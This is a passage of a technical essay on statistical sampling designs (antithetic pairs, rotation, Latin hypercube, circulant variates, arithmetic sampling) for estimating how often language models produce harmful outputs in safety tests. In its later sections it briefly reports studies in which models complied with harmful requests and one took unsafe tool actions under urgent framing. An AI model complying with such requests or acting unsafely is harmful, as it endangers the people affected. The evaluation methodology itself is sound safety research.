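The ratio never exceeds 1, whatever the failure rates in the twenty topics, so the design is much safer than pairing U with 1 − U, which can double the variance.

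Larger blocks don't help here. With two prompts from each topic, the ratio stays at 0.81, although the floor for blocks of forty is 0.61. The remaining variance comes from differences within the dangerous topic. If a fifth of its prompts always fail, a tester who could rank them by danger might lower the ratio by spreading each block across the ranking. If instead every prompt in the topic has a 20% chance of failing on each response, no arrangement of prompts can bring the ratio below 0.81, because prompt variation accounts for only 19% of the total variance.

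Anthropic's test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas and suggests what to expect from real data. At the 5.33% failure rate on the developer interface, the lowest possible variance ratio for blocks of 16 is 0.16. Blocks with one prompt per area would reach it only if all failures fell in a single area, which would require the model to fail on 85% of that area's prompts. If four equally common areas shared the failures evenly, the ratio would be 0.83.

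### Blocks as points in a cube

Without ready-made topics, a tester can build blocks from d numbers U₁, …, U_d that are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and tend to offset each other. The rule for pairs, which matches u with 1 − u, doesn't extend to three numbers because applying it twice returns the first number. For example, 0.2 gives 0.8, and 0.8 gives 0.2 again. Craiu and Meng (2005), who worked on simulations run in parallel, describe antithetic sampling as a way to induce stratification, which means spreading the draws over different parts of the range.

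Casarin and colleagues brought many such designs into one framework, published in *Statistical Science* in 2024. They treat the d numbers as the coordinates of a single point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. For an ordinary antithetic pair, the cube is a square and the point lies on the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The general method replaces this diagonal with a collection of line segments:

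1. Choose a fixed set of points in the cube, called vertices, and decide which of them to join by segments.
2. Pick one segment at random, with the same probability for each.
3. Pick a point at random along it. If the segment joins vertices x and y, and V is a uniform number, the point is Vx + (1 − V)y.
4. Use the d coordinates of this point as the uniform numbers for the block.

The first step happens once, and the others repeat for every block. One uniform number W is enough for both random choices. When W is multiplied by the number of segments, the whole part of the product selects the segment and the fractional part serves as V.

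The design is only valid if each coordinate by itself is uniform. Along one segment, a coordinate is spread evenly between its values at the two ends. If those values are L apart, its density there is 1/L. The overall density at a value u is the average over all segments, where segments that don't cover u count as zero. This average has to equal 1 everywhere. Casarin and colleagues prove that three conditions guarantee it:

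- every segment has some length in every coordinate, since otherwise a single value would have a positive probability;
- in each coordinate, the lowest vertex value is 0 and the highest is 1;
- for every stretch between neighbouring vertex values except the last, (1/|E|) Σ 1/L_k = 1, where |E| is the number of segments and the sum covers the segments k that span the stretch.

The last stretch then has the right density automatically, because the total probability is 1.

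A case with three segments illustrates the third condition. Suppose one coordinate runs from 0 to b on the first segment, from b to 1 on the second and from 1 back to 0 on the third. Its density is (1/b + 1)/3 below b and [1/(1 − b) + 1]/3 above b. Both equal 1 only if b = ½.

Each coordinate needs its own check. In a two-dimensional example by Casarin and colleagues, the first coordinate has this form with b = ½, but the second stays between 0 and ½. Prompts produced from the second coordinate would never come from the upper half of the range, so the sampling would miss any failures there.

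### Four constructions

*Rotation sampling* starts with one uniform number U and adds 1/d, 2/d and so on, subtracting 1 whenever the result exceeds 1. With d = 4 and U = 0.13, the block is 0.13, 0.38, 0.63 and 0.88. Fishman and Huang developed it from Hammersley and Morton's original proposal for more than two draws. In the segment framework, it has d segments, each covering a strip of width 1/d in every coordinate, so the density is d/d = 1. For d = 2, it is the pairing from the previous section that adds ½ to U.

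*Latin hypercube sampling*, which McKay, Beckman and Conover introduced in 1979, divides the range from 0 to 1 into d equal strips, draws one number at random from each strip and assigns the numbers to the members of the block in random order. The numbers' positions within their strips are independent, so each coordinate needs its own V, and the point is spread over a small box instead of a segment. Casarin and colleagues show that the coordinates remain uniform under this extension. If each strip holds the prompts of one topic, this is the twenty-topic design.

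The 1982 *Arvidsen-Johnsson construction* uses doubling. A block of three draws consists of U, the fractional part of U + ½, and 1 minus the fractional part of 2U. If U is 0.2, the draws are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, and if U is 0.9, they are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Both blocks add up to 1.5. Larger blocks also use the fractional parts of 2U + ½, 4U + ½ and so on, and a block of d draws always adds up to d/2. The number of segments is 2^(d−2), or 262,144 for a block of twenty.

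The paper introduces *circulant variates*. The simplest version has d vertices, joined by segments in a ring. The first vertex has coordinates evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and each later vertex shifts the previous one's coordinates one place to the left, with the first moving to the end. For d = 3, the vertices are (0, ½, 1), (½, 1, 0) and (1, 0, ½), which form a triangle. Along its sides, every coordinate follows the three-segment pattern with b = ½, so all three are uniform. The coordinates sum to 1.5 at each vertex and therefore at every point on the sides.

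A tester can produce the simplest circulant variates without using the geometry. Casarin and colleagues show that, once shuffled, these variates match Gerow and Holbrook's 1996 scheme. In that scheme, the tester draws U₁, computes (1 − U₁)/(d − 1), (2 − U₁)/(d − 1), and so on up to (d − 1 − U₁)/(d − 1), and shuffles the d numbers. With d = 5 and U₁ = 0.3, the other four numbers are 0.175, 0.425, 0.675 and 0.925, and all five sum to 2.5.

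### Constant sums and the ranking of designs

The Arvidsen-Johnsson construction and circulant variates both produce *constant-sum vectors*, sets of random numbers whose total never changes. The simplest example is the pair U and 1 − U. *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (2023) calls these vectors "joint mixes" and explains that they exist only for some sets of marginal distributions. The review *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (2015) listed the question of exactly when they exist as an open problem. For uniform numbers, they exist in any block of two or more.

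If the outcome rises linearly with u, every block with a constant sum has exactly the right average, so the variance is zero. For other monotone outcomes, Casarin and colleagues use the *concordance order*. One design is below another in this order if its numbers are less likely to be all low together and less likely to be all high together, whatever cut-offs define low and high. Its variance is then no higher than the other's for every monotone outcome. No design is below a constant-sum design, but two constant-sum designs may not be comparable.

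The paper ranks the designs by a version of Spearman's ρ for several variables, which depends on the average product of the d uniform numbers. Lower values indicate stronger negative dependence. The Latin hypercube column follows from the paper's formula.

| Block size | Rotation | Latin hypercube | Arvidsen-Johnsson | Circulant (ring) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.333 | −0.444 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.56 |
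| 4 | −0.217 | −0.268 | −0.282 | −0.284 | −0.32 |
| 5 | −0.137 | −0.161 | −0.164 | −0.166 | −0.18 |

Rotation sampling comes last at every block size, and circulant variates come first or tie for first. But these figures measure dependence between the uniform numbers, while the variance of the estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures. Fixing the sum of the uniform numbers doesn't fix the number of failures. In a block of twenty at p = 1%, no design could fix it, because the expected number of failures is 0.2 and the actual number must be whole.

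### What the Kullback-Leibler theorem establishes

The paper's abstract also describes the designs as optimal "in the Kullback–Leibler sense", but the theorem behind this phrase is not about whether they have the lowest possible variance.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

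D(P‖Q) = E_P[log(dP/dQ)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if P is spread evenly over the lower half of the range and Q over all of it, the ratio of P's density to Q's is 2 at every draw from P, and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

Casarin and colleagues apply this to one coordinate at a time. They keep the number of vertices and the choice of which ones to join fixed, and vary only the positions of the vertices. Let K be the segment drawn and U_l the coordinate. P is the joint distribution of U_l and K that the method produces. Q is the distribution in which every segment is equally likely and U_l is uniform and independent of K. Consider the problem of choosing the vertex values in coordinate l, with the lowest fixed at 0 and the highest at 1, so as to minimize

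−(1/|E|) Σ log L_k,

where the sum now covers all segments. Theorem 3 states that this problem is equivalent to minimizing D(P‖Q). Theorem 2 states that its solutions are exactly the vertex values that satisfy the third condition for uniformity. Together, the theorems imply that a coordinate is uniform when its vertices are placed so that the divergence is as small as the chosen pattern of segments allows.

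Casarin and colleagues prove Theorem 3 with a short calculation. On segment k, the coordinate has density 1/L_k and Q has density 1, so the logarithm of their ratio is −log L_k. Averaging over the segments gives the expression above.

For the three-segment case, the lengths are b, 1 − b and 1, so the divergence is

D = −[log b + log(1 − b)]/3.

Its derivative is zero when 1/b = 1/(1 − b), which is also when the densities on both sides of b are equal. The last column of the table gives the average estimate when the true rate is 1%, all failures have u above 0.99, and the tester uses only this coordinate.

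| Inner point b | Density below b | Density above b | Divergence | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.67 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70% |
| 0.3 | 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.81% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 1.44 | 0.52 | 1.44% |

At b = ½ the coordinate is exactly uniform and the bias disappears, but the divergence is still about 0.46. It can't reach zero because under Q the coordinate is also independent of the segment. With this method, if the first segment is drawn, the coordinate must be below ½.

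The theorem therefore guarantees correct marginal distributions, which make the estimate unbiased. It doesn't guarantee a small variance, because the divergence doesn't depend on how the members of a block are related to each other. In two dimensions, the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0) gives the antithetic pair V and 1 − V, and the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives V twice. In both designs, each coordinate covers the whole range on a single segment, so the divergence is log 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. If the model fails when u is above 0.99, the antithetic pair has a variance ratio of 0.99 and the repeated draw has a ratio of 2.

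A design with a lower divergence is not necessarily better. Rotation sampling with d = 20 has segments of length 1/20 in every coordinate, so its divergence is log 20, or about 3.0. The antithetic pair has a divergence of zero, yet for the same failures above 0.99, rotation sampling has a variance ratio of 0.81, well below the pair's. Casarin and colleagues list extending the theory beyond single coordinates as future work.

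Requiring a constant sum ties the coordinates together, because the coordinates of every vertex must then add up to d/2. The minimization is still convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. But if the vertex values that make the coordinates uniform don't meet the constant-sum requirement, the constrained solution won't be uniform. Circulant variates satisfy both the uniformity and constant-sum conditions. A tester who designs a new pattern of segments should check the uniformity conditions directly.

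### Rotation sampling and failures in one interval

Despite its low rank, rotation sampling reaches the block floor whenever the failures fill a single interval of U. Its points are 1/d apart, so the number in an interval of width p is dp rounded either down or up. This count has mean dp, so its variance must be f(1 − f). For this yes-or-no case, Fishman and Huang found that the rate estimated from one block has variance f(1 − f)/d², which is at most 1/(4d²). *VASR* (2026), a paper on steering image generators towards high-reward outputs, uses the same property of evenly spaced points to decide how many copies of each partly finished sample to keep.

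The position of the interval makes no difference, even if the interval wraps around, as in the earlier example where half the failures are at each end of the range and pairing U with 1 − U doubles the variance. With 1,000 prompts in a single rotation block, the standard error would be at most 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for independent prompts at a failure rate of 1%.

Designs with a better Spearman's ρ can do worse on the same failures. The table gives variance ratios for blocks of five at p = 1%, where the lowest possible ratio is 0.96. The last row is the version that Casarin and colleagues use in their simulations. It places one number in each strip, as in Latin hypercube sampling, but takes the positions within the strips from circulant variates.

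| Design | Failures above 0.99 | Failures between 0.195 and 0.205 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Latin hypercube | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Circulant variates | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| Circulant variates within strips | 0.96 | 1.06 |

When the failures are at the upper end, the outcome is monotone and all four designs reach the floor, so the ranking makes no difference. When the failures are around 0.2, circulant variates are 36% worse than independent prompts, because if U₁ is close to 0.2, then (1 − U₁)/4 is too, and two members of the block fail together. The same happens near 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The ordinary pair has this weakness at 0.5, where U and 1 − U are equal. Latin hypercube sampling loses a little around 0.2 because that is the boundary between two strips, and both can produce a failure.

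Whether failures fill one interval depends on how the tester orders the prompts along U, and real failures may well be scattered. *Negative association, ordering and convergence of resampling methods* (2017) gives a small example of what can go wrong, using three neighbouring intervals that are each half as wide as the gap between the points. The two outer intervals start one gap apart, so evenly spaced points hit both or neither. They hit both half the time, compared with a quarter if the hits were independent. *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* has a more extreme case, in which the variance doesn't shrink to zero as the number of points grows.

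Template-based test sets could easily create this problem. Suppose a tester lists prompts by topic, using the same twenty role-play frames in the same order for each of twenty topics. A rotation block of twenty then uses one frame for all twenty topics. If one frame gets a harmful response 20% of the time in every topic and the others never do, p is again 1%. But a block now has either no chance of a failure or an average of four failures, and its variance is 4.6 times that of independent prompts. Shuffling the frames separately within each topic brings the ratio back to about 1 on average, but gives up any gain from a good ordering within topics.

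## The central limit theorem and why interacting causes of failure limit the gain

A tester who shuffles role-play frames separately within each topic treats a prompt as a combination of two independent inputs. Most prompts have more inputs, such as topic, tone, language and length, and a design can spread each of them evenly over a block. The benefit depends on whether the inputs change the failure rate separately or only in combination. Casarin and colleagues prove a central limit theorem that describes this dependence for large blocks.

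### Separate effects and the residual

Suppose q independent inputs determine the outcome, and each comes from its own uniform number. (The paper writes p for the number of inputs, but here p remains the harmful-output rate.) The *effect* of input i is the difference that its value makes to the failure rate when all the other inputs vary freely:

gᵢ(uᵢ) = E[g(U) | Uᵢ = uᵢ] − p.

If 3% of all prompts fail and 5% of those in Swahili do, the effect of Swahili is +2 percentage points. The outcome then splits into

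g(u) = p + g₁(u₁) + … + g_q(u_q) + r(u).

The sum of the effects is the *additive part*. The *residual* r is whatever remains, and it contains everything that depends on particular combinations of inputs. Because the inputs are independent, no two of these terms are correlated, so their variances add up:

p(1 − p) = Var(g₁) + … + Var(g_q) + Var(r).

Response variation, which spreading the prompts can't reduce, counts as part of the residual.

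A yes-or-no outcome that depends on two inputs always has a residual. Suppose changing only the topic of a harmless prompt makes it fail, which raises the outcome from 0 to 1, and changing only the tone does the same. If the outcome were purely additive, making both changes would raise it to 2, but it can only be 0 or 1. Failure probabilities can still be additive, for example if an urgent tone adds one percentage point in every topic.

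### The theorem and its conditions

To spread several inputs at once, the tester applies Latin hypercube sampling to each input, with a separate shuffle for each. A block of 1,000 prompts then contains exactly 100 on each of ten equally common topics and exactly 100 in each of ten equally common tones. The shuffles still pair topics with tones at random.

Let p̂ be the share of failures in one such block. Theorem 5 of the paper states that, if the outcome is bounded and the inputs are independent, then as the block size d grows

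√d (p̂ − p) → N(0, Var(r)),

where N(0, Var(r)) is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance Var(r). In a large block, the estimate is therefore roughly normal around p with variance Var(r)/d. With d independent prompts the variance would be p(1 − p)/d, so the variance ratio approaches 1 minus the additive part's share of the total variance.

The additive part nearly cancels because the block contains every value of every input in almost exactly the right proportion, so each input's effect averages close to zero however the values are shuffled. The residual depends on which values are combined. Shuffling makes those combinations random, so the residual varies about as much as it would in an independent sample.

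Most of these results are older than the paper. McKay, Beckman and Conover showed in 1979 that the estimate is unbiased, and that its variance is no larger than with independent sampling if the outcome is monotone in every input. Stein derived the variance formula in 1987 for any outcome with a finite variance, and Owen proved the central limit theorem for bounded outcomes in 1992. Casarin and colleagues add that the limit is the same whether the tester chooses the positions within the strips independently, from circulant variates, or in some other way. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is because a point's position within a narrow strip matters only if the strip contains the edge of a failing region, and few strips do. Ranking designs by Spearman's ρ is therefore of little use when blocks are large.

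An outcome of 0 or 1 and a judge's score between 0 and 1 are both bounded. Unbounded scores can also qualify, because a later proof by Loh, cited by Hakimi (2025) in *Robust estimation with latin hypercube sampling*, requires only a finite third moment.

Independence is the harder condition to meet because topic and language are often related in real traffic. Casarin and colleagues point out that a sampler can produce dependent inputs from independent uniform numbers, for example by using one number to draw the language and a second to draw a topic from that language's distribution. The theorem then applies to the uniform numbers. But the topic that the second number selects now depends on the language, so 0.3 might select fraud in one language and weapons in another. This moves part of the topic's effect into the residual.

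### Guarantees for large and small blocks

Var(r) can't exceed p(1 − p), so in the limit the design is never worse than independent sampling. With a single input there are no combinations, so the residual is zero and the leading term of the variance vanishes. This agrees with the result for rotation sampling when the failures fill one interval. Hakimi's version of the theorem requires a nonzero residual variance because, with one input, the number of failures may alternate between two neighbouring whole numbers, which is far from a normal distribution.

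The central limit theorem applies as the size of a single block grows, so it guarantees nothing about small blocks. Suppose a model fails exactly when two inputs are both in the lower half or both in the upper half of their ranges. Latin hypercube sampling in blocks of two gives the second prompt the opposite half on both inputs. Either both prompts fail or neither does, so the variance of the estimated failure rate is twice what it would be with the same number of independent prompts.

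A separate 1997 result by Owen limits how much the variance can increase. Boschini and Gerosa (2026), in *Latin hypercube sampling to reduce the variance in Monte Carlo integration*, state it as a guarantee that the variance with d points is never larger than that of d − 1 independent points. The variance ratio relative to d independent points is therefore at most d/(d − 1), which is 2 for pairs, 1.05 for blocks of twenty and 1.001 for blocks of 1,000. The example with two halves reaches the limit for pairs.

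The theorem also doesn't provide a confidence interval from one block, because the tester doesn't know Var(r) and a block produces only one value of p̂. The ordinary formula for the standard error uses an estimate of p(1 − p)/d, which is too large if the design has reduced the variance.

The tester also has to choose the number of prompts in advance. Boschini and Gerosa note that adding points to a finished Latin hypercube generally spoils its even spread, although partial remedies exist. An evaluation that stops early or adds prompts after a surprising result therefore loses some of the benefit.

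### Failures that need two or three conditions at once

Suppose each input has ten equally likely levels, and a prompt fails only if its topic and its tone each have one particular level, say weapons and urgency. Then p is 1%. Among prompts about weapons the failure rate is 10%, and among all others it is zero. The variance of the topic's effect is

0.1 × 0.1² − 0.01² = 0.0009.

Tone contributes the same amount, so the separate effects account for 0.0018 of the total variance of 0.0099 (about 18%), and the other 82% is residual.

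If failure also needs a particular language, p falls to 0.1%. Each effect now has a variance of 0.000009, and the three together account for about 2.7% of the total variance. In general, if failure needs one particular level of each of k inputs with L levels, the additive share is k(L − 1)/(Lᵏ − 1).

The same result follows from counting prompts. In a block of 1,000, exactly 100 prompts are about weapons and exactly 100 are urgent. The number of failures is the number of prompts that are both, which depends on the shuffles. The variance of this number is 8.1, compared with 9.9 for independent prompts. The table gives the exact variance ratios for several block sizes.

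| Block size | Two conditions (p = 1%) | Three conditions (p = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.826 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.819 | 0.973 |
| Limit from the theorem | 0.818 | 0.973 |

Blocks of 100 prompts achieve nearly all of the possible gain. The confidence interval narrows by about 10% when failure depends on two conditions and by 1.4% when it depends on three. Splitting 1,000 prompts into 100 blocks of ten would lose about half the gain with two conditions and two thirds with three.

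Boschini and Gerosa describe *orthogonal arrays*, which can recover some of the rest by spreading every pair of inputs evenly as well as every single input. In the example with three conditions, effects that depend on pairs of inputs account for another 24% of the variance, so the ratio could fall from 0.97 to 0.73. The standard construction requires the number of prompts to be the square of a prime. With 961 prompts (31 squared), it can handle up to 32 inputs.

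A tester who knows which inputs interact can also merge them into a single input. *The generalization of Latin hypercube sampling* (2015) develops this idea for outcomes that are sums of a few simpler functions, each with its own group of interacting inputs. In the example with two conditions, a block of 100 prompts could include every combination of topic and tone once. It would always contain exactly one failure, so the variance would be zero. Merging more inputs is harder because three inputs have 1,000 combinations and four have 10,000.

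### Tests on functions with many inputs

Casarin and colleagues tested their method on an average over 100 inputs, using circulant variates within strips. The function was the product of 100 factors of the form

1 + aτⁱ(xᵢ − ½),

where a sets how strongly the inputs matter and τ how quickly the later ones lose influence. They tried 15 combinations of a and τ with 10 to 1,000 points and repeated each experiment 10,000 times.

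The method had the smallest error when the function was close to additive, meaning a sum of separate effects. When the function was far from additive, the error was the same as with independent sampling, but the points took longer to generate. If all inputs matter equally (τ = 1), the function's formula gives an additive share of 96% at a = 0.1 and 0.3% at a = 1. Interactions dominate at a = 1 because each factor multiplies all the others, even though the form of each factor stays the same.

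The comparison also included Sobol' points, a fixed sequence that covers the cube very evenly. They did better than the antithetic method when the function depended on inputs in groups of two or three and the number of points was large. In the most extreme case, where nearly all the inputs interacted, their error was orders of magnitude larger than that of independent sampling. The antithetic method is therefore a fairly safe choice when a tester knows nothing about the interactions, but it may be no better than independent sampling.

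These functions vary smoothly, unlike a harmful-or-harmless verdict. A closer example to a failure rate comes from astronomy, where Boschini and Gerosa estimated the detectable fraction of a population of black hole mergers, each described by 15 inputs such as mass, spin and distance. The chance of detecting a merger rises steeply once its signal is strong enough, so most mergers are either almost certain to be detected or almost certain to be missed. Only 1.7% of the variance was additive, while 12.4% came from interactions between pairs of inputs and 85.9% from interactions among three or more.

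With 994,009 simulated mergers per estimate, the variance ratio was 0.96 for Latin hypercube sampling and 0.89 for orthogonal arrays. Neither differed significantly from 1, because 200 repetitions were only enough to detect variance reductions of more than about 20%. The authors still recommend orthogonal arrays for future work, since simulating a merger takes far more computation than choosing its inputs. The same reasoning could apply to prompts that a program assembles from a list of topics, tones and languages.

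### When one input accounts for most failures

The evidence on arithmetic problems looks more encouraging at first, since a single value of one input sometimes accounted for more than 80% of a model's failures. Kim and colleagues measured this concentration across all their tests as the distance between the actual distribution of an input's values among failures and an even distribution. The distance is 0 when failures are spread evenly and approaches 1 when a few values out of many account for all of them. For the most uneven input in each of 17 pairs of model and problem, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.98, with a median of 0.87.

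Several inputs were often uneven at once. In 13 of the 17 pairs, the second most uneven input also had a distance above 0.5, which suggests that many failures need a combination of input values. For example, one published failure of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was on 35 × 43. The value 35 appeared in 81% of the model's failures on that problem, but 35 alone may not be enough to cause a failure.

Even strong concentration on one value doesn't guarantee a large additive share. Suppose a value occurs in a fraction w of prompts and in a fraction s of failures. Separating prompts with this value from all others accounts for

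[p/(1 − p)] × (s − w)² / [w(1 − w)]

of the total variance. The table applies this to a value that occurs in 5% of prompts and 82% of failures.

| Overall failure rate p | Failure rate with this value | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 66% |
| 1% | 16% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

Failures are equally concentrated in every row, but when they are rare, most prompts with the dangerous value still don't produce one. Holding the number of such prompts constant then does little to reduce the variation in the number of failures. Kim and colleagues studied failure rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, where antithetic designs could gain very little from a pattern like this. They instead used the pattern to sample the dangerous values more often, which is a different method.

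### How refusal failures vary by topic, language and framing

No published study seems to have split harmful outputs into separate effects and a residual in this way, but several report failure rates by topic, language or framing. If the levels of an input are equally common, the input's share of the total variance is the variance of these rates divided by p(1 − p).

Topic has the largest effects. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, asked five open models for help with 140 harmful activities in seven domains. The models complied with 14.7% of requests about human trafficking and 85.7% of requests to design surveillance systems. Bugaud also tested five closed models through a coding assistant. One of them, GPT-4.1, complied with 35% of requests about science fraud, 35% of those about surveillance, 18.3% of those about labour abuses and none in the other four domains. These seven rates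 have a variance of 0.024. The total variance of the outcomes is p(1 − p) = 0.110, where p is the mean rate, so topic accounts for about 22% of it.

Language matters much less by itself. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations to 315 prompts in ten languages. Across 16 configurations of the Grok models, the failure rate was highest in English, at 22.0%, and lowest in Bengali, at 12.3%. Wherever the other eight languages fall between these two rates, language can account for less than 2% of the variance.

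The effect of language depends on the prompt and the model. Zhang and colleagues predicted which responses would be unsafe and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on language alone scored 0.531. A statistical model with separate terms for prompts, languages and AI models scored 0.888, and adding a term for particular combinations of prompt and language raised this to 0.940. The effect can reverse direction, since 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, while many others did worse in languages such as Swahili or Javanese. Some of the interaction came from the test set itself, in which one translation changed a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it.

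The results for framing depend on how much the wording changes the request. In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, a separate study from the one on arithmetic, Kim (2026) wrote 52 harmful tasks in six Korean forms that kept the goal fixed. When Qwen3-32B could use software tools, it took unsafe actions in 1.9% of runs with polite requests and 15.4% with urgent ones. Framing accounts for about 3.5% of the variance in these results. In a follow-up test that removed instructions to skip checks, the difference for urgency was not statistically significant.

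The follow-up also gives some evidence that framing and task interact. One form of request led to unsafe actions on 12 of the 52 tasks, and three other forms led to unsafe actions on nine more. Some of these nine may have appeared only because the model had more attempts, since the comparison did not hold the number of runs equal.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) found a larger effect from a larger change. Replacing a request to do something with a question about whether it was acceptable raised refusals from 52% to 88% across eight models. But asking whether fraud is acceptable is arguably a different request, and a target distribution may contain few such questions.

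| Input | Models | Failure rates | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (seven domains) | GPT-4.1 | 0% to 35% | 22% |
| Language (ten) | 16 Grok configurations | 12.3% to 22.0% | under 2% |
| Framing (six forms, same goal) | Qwen3-32B with tools | 1.9% to 15.4% | 3.5% |
| Request or question | Eight models | 12% to 48% | 15% |

Chance differences between small groups of prompts probably inflate these shares a little. Spreading prompts evenly over Bugaud's seven domains would have narrowed GPT-4.1's confidence interval by about 12%, and spreading them evenly over languages would have narrowed Grok's by less than 1%.

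The possible gain is smaller for the safest models. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 0.2% of Bugaud's requests. At that rate, the floor for blocks of seven means that using seven equally common domains can reduce variance by at most 1.2%.

Finer topics raise this limit and would probably capture more of the variance. Within the labour domain, the open models complied with none of the requests about exploiting migrants but with 84% of those about monitoring workers. Treating the whole domain as one topic misses that difference. With 140 equally common scenarios instead of seven domains, the limit at a failure rate of 0.2% rises from 1.2% to 28%, but each block then needs at least 140 prompts.

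## Generating paired prompts and responses from uniform numbers

A tester needs a *sampler*, a procedure that turns uniform numbers into text, to spread prompts over topics, tones and languages. Let Φ(u) be the text the sampler produces from the number u, and suppose that Φ(U) follows the target distribution whenever U is uniform. The mirrored number 1 − U and the evenly spaced shifts used in rotation sampling are also uniform, so each text Φ produces from them follows the target distribution too, however irregular Φ is.

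The estimated rate therefore stays unbiased. Whether failures offset each other depends on where the sampler places harmful texts between 0 and 1.

The guarantee covers only the sampler's own distribution. If a language model writes prompts to imitate a chatbot's users, pairing does not correct for differences between those prompts and real traffic.

### Filling in a template

The simplest sampler fills in a template with slots for features such as topic, tone and language. Each slot gets its own uniform number, and each possible value of the slot is assigned an interval whose length equals its share of the target distribution. If 70% of prompts are in English and 30% in Swahili, numbers below 0.7 select English. The tester has to mirror the number rather than the language, because switching languages for the second prompt in each pair would make 70% of the second prompts Swahili.

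The order of a slot's levels affects how much mirroring reduces the variance. Suppose a slot has five equally common topics, and the model fails half the time in one of them and never in the others, so p is 10%. Mirroring pairs the first topic with the fifth, the second with the fourth, and the third with itself. If the dangerous topic is third, a fifth of all pairs have both members in it, and the variance ratio is 1.44. If it is in any other position, it is always paired with a safe topic, and the ratio is 0.89, the lowest that pairs can reach at this p.

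With an even number of equally common topics, no topic is paired with itself, but two dangerous topics could still be paired with each other. Listing each slot's levels from least to most dangerous prevents this. The failure probability then never falls as any of the uniform numbers rises, so mirroring all of them at once can't increase the variance. But the order has to hold whatever the other slots contain, and the tester has to know it in advance. No single order of languages works for every model.

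A balanced block, with one prompt from each of the five topics, has a variance ratio of 0.56 wherever the dangerous topic is in the list. For templates, balanced blocks are therefore safer and more effective than mirrored pairs.

### Arithmetic sampling

Templates produce repetitive prompts. A language model can write more varied ones, and Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Arithmetic Sampling*, showed how to generate a whole text from a single uniform number, which they call a code point. They adapted arithmetic coding, a technique from data compression:

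1. List the model's tokens in a fixed order and divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each possible first token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities.
2. Choose the token whose interval contains the code point c.
3. Divide that interval in proportion to the probabilities of the second token, given the first, and choose the token whose part contains c.
4. Continue until the model produces its end-of-text token.

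Each possible text has its own interval, whose length is the probability of that text. A uniform code point therefore selects each text with the same probability as ordinary sampling. Texts that begin the same way have intervals next to each other.

Intervals shrink quickly as a text grows, so *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for drawing many responses at once, rescales the code point c after every token. If the chosen interval starts at ℓ and has length w, the sampler replaces c with (c − ℓ)/w and uses the result to choose the next token from the full range. Each text needs only its own code point, so the sampler can generate all the texts in a block in parallel with almost no extra computation.

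The simplest example has one-token texts, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Numbers from 0 to 0.6 give A, and the rest give B. Suppose B is harmful. If c is above 0.6, then 1 − c is below 0.4 and gives A, so c and 1 − c never both give B. The covariance is 0 − 0.4² = −0.16 and the variance of one outcome is 0.24, so ρ is −⅔. The variance ratio is ⅓, the lowest possible when 40% of outputs are harmful.

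Vilnis and colleagues used evenly spaced codes instead of mirrored ones. They shifted every code in a block by the same random number, as in rotation sampling, because fixed codes would give a biased estimate. For example, with a single code fixed at 0.5, the sampler would always produce A, and the estimated rate of B would be zero.

Their formula places N codes 1/(N + 1) apart, which leaves one gap twice as wide as the others. For two texts, the codes are a third of the range apart, so both can fall in B's interval, and the variance ratio in the example is 0.61. The lattice version of Li and colleagues' method spaces N codes 1/N apart, which is the same as rotation sampling. This brings the example's ratio back to ⅓. The difference between the two spacings is negligible in large blocks.

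### Results from 2023 to 2026

Vilnis and colleagues tested arithmetic sampling on translation and summarization with T5-base, a small model even at the time. For each of 100 inputs, they estimated the average quality score of the model's outputs 100 times. The standard deviation of these estimates was always lower than with independent sampling, and about half as large once each estimate used around 16 outputs. Sixteen outputs generated from evenly spaced numbers therefore estimated the average about as precisely as 64 independent outputs.

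These scores are a favourable case because they varied continuously instead of being mostly zero. The gain on individual sentences was clearest at low temperatures, where a few likely texts account for most of the probability.

*Quasi-Random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models* (Amballa, Parashar and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to reasoning, taking a majority vote over 40 answers to each question. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was higher than with independent answers by 4.75 percentage points for Gemma-7B and 3.25 for Llama-2-7B. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the gains were 0.1 and 1.05 points. The method improves the vote by making the 40 answers more varied. It can't change the average accuracy of a single answer, because each one still follows the model's distribution.

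*DecompressionLM* (2026) reported less encouraging results. It extracted legal concepts from a seven-billion-parameter model by generating 2,048 texts per run, and found about as many concepts with evenly spread codes as with random codes or ordinary sampling. Evenly spread codes did make repeated runs slightly more consistent, with an overlap of 0.316 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.279 for random codes and 0.271 for ordinary sampling.

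Li and colleagues reported the best results so far, on four kinds of puzzle. They measured how often at least one of k responses was correct, and evenly spaced codes matched independent sampling with 25% to 47% fewer responses. They also proved that if a single response is correct with probability s, the chance that at least one of k is correct can't exceed the smaller of ks and 1, however the responses depend on one another. Independent sampling falls furthest below this limit when k = 1/s, where it succeeds about 63% of the time. Evenly spaced codes often came close to the limit.

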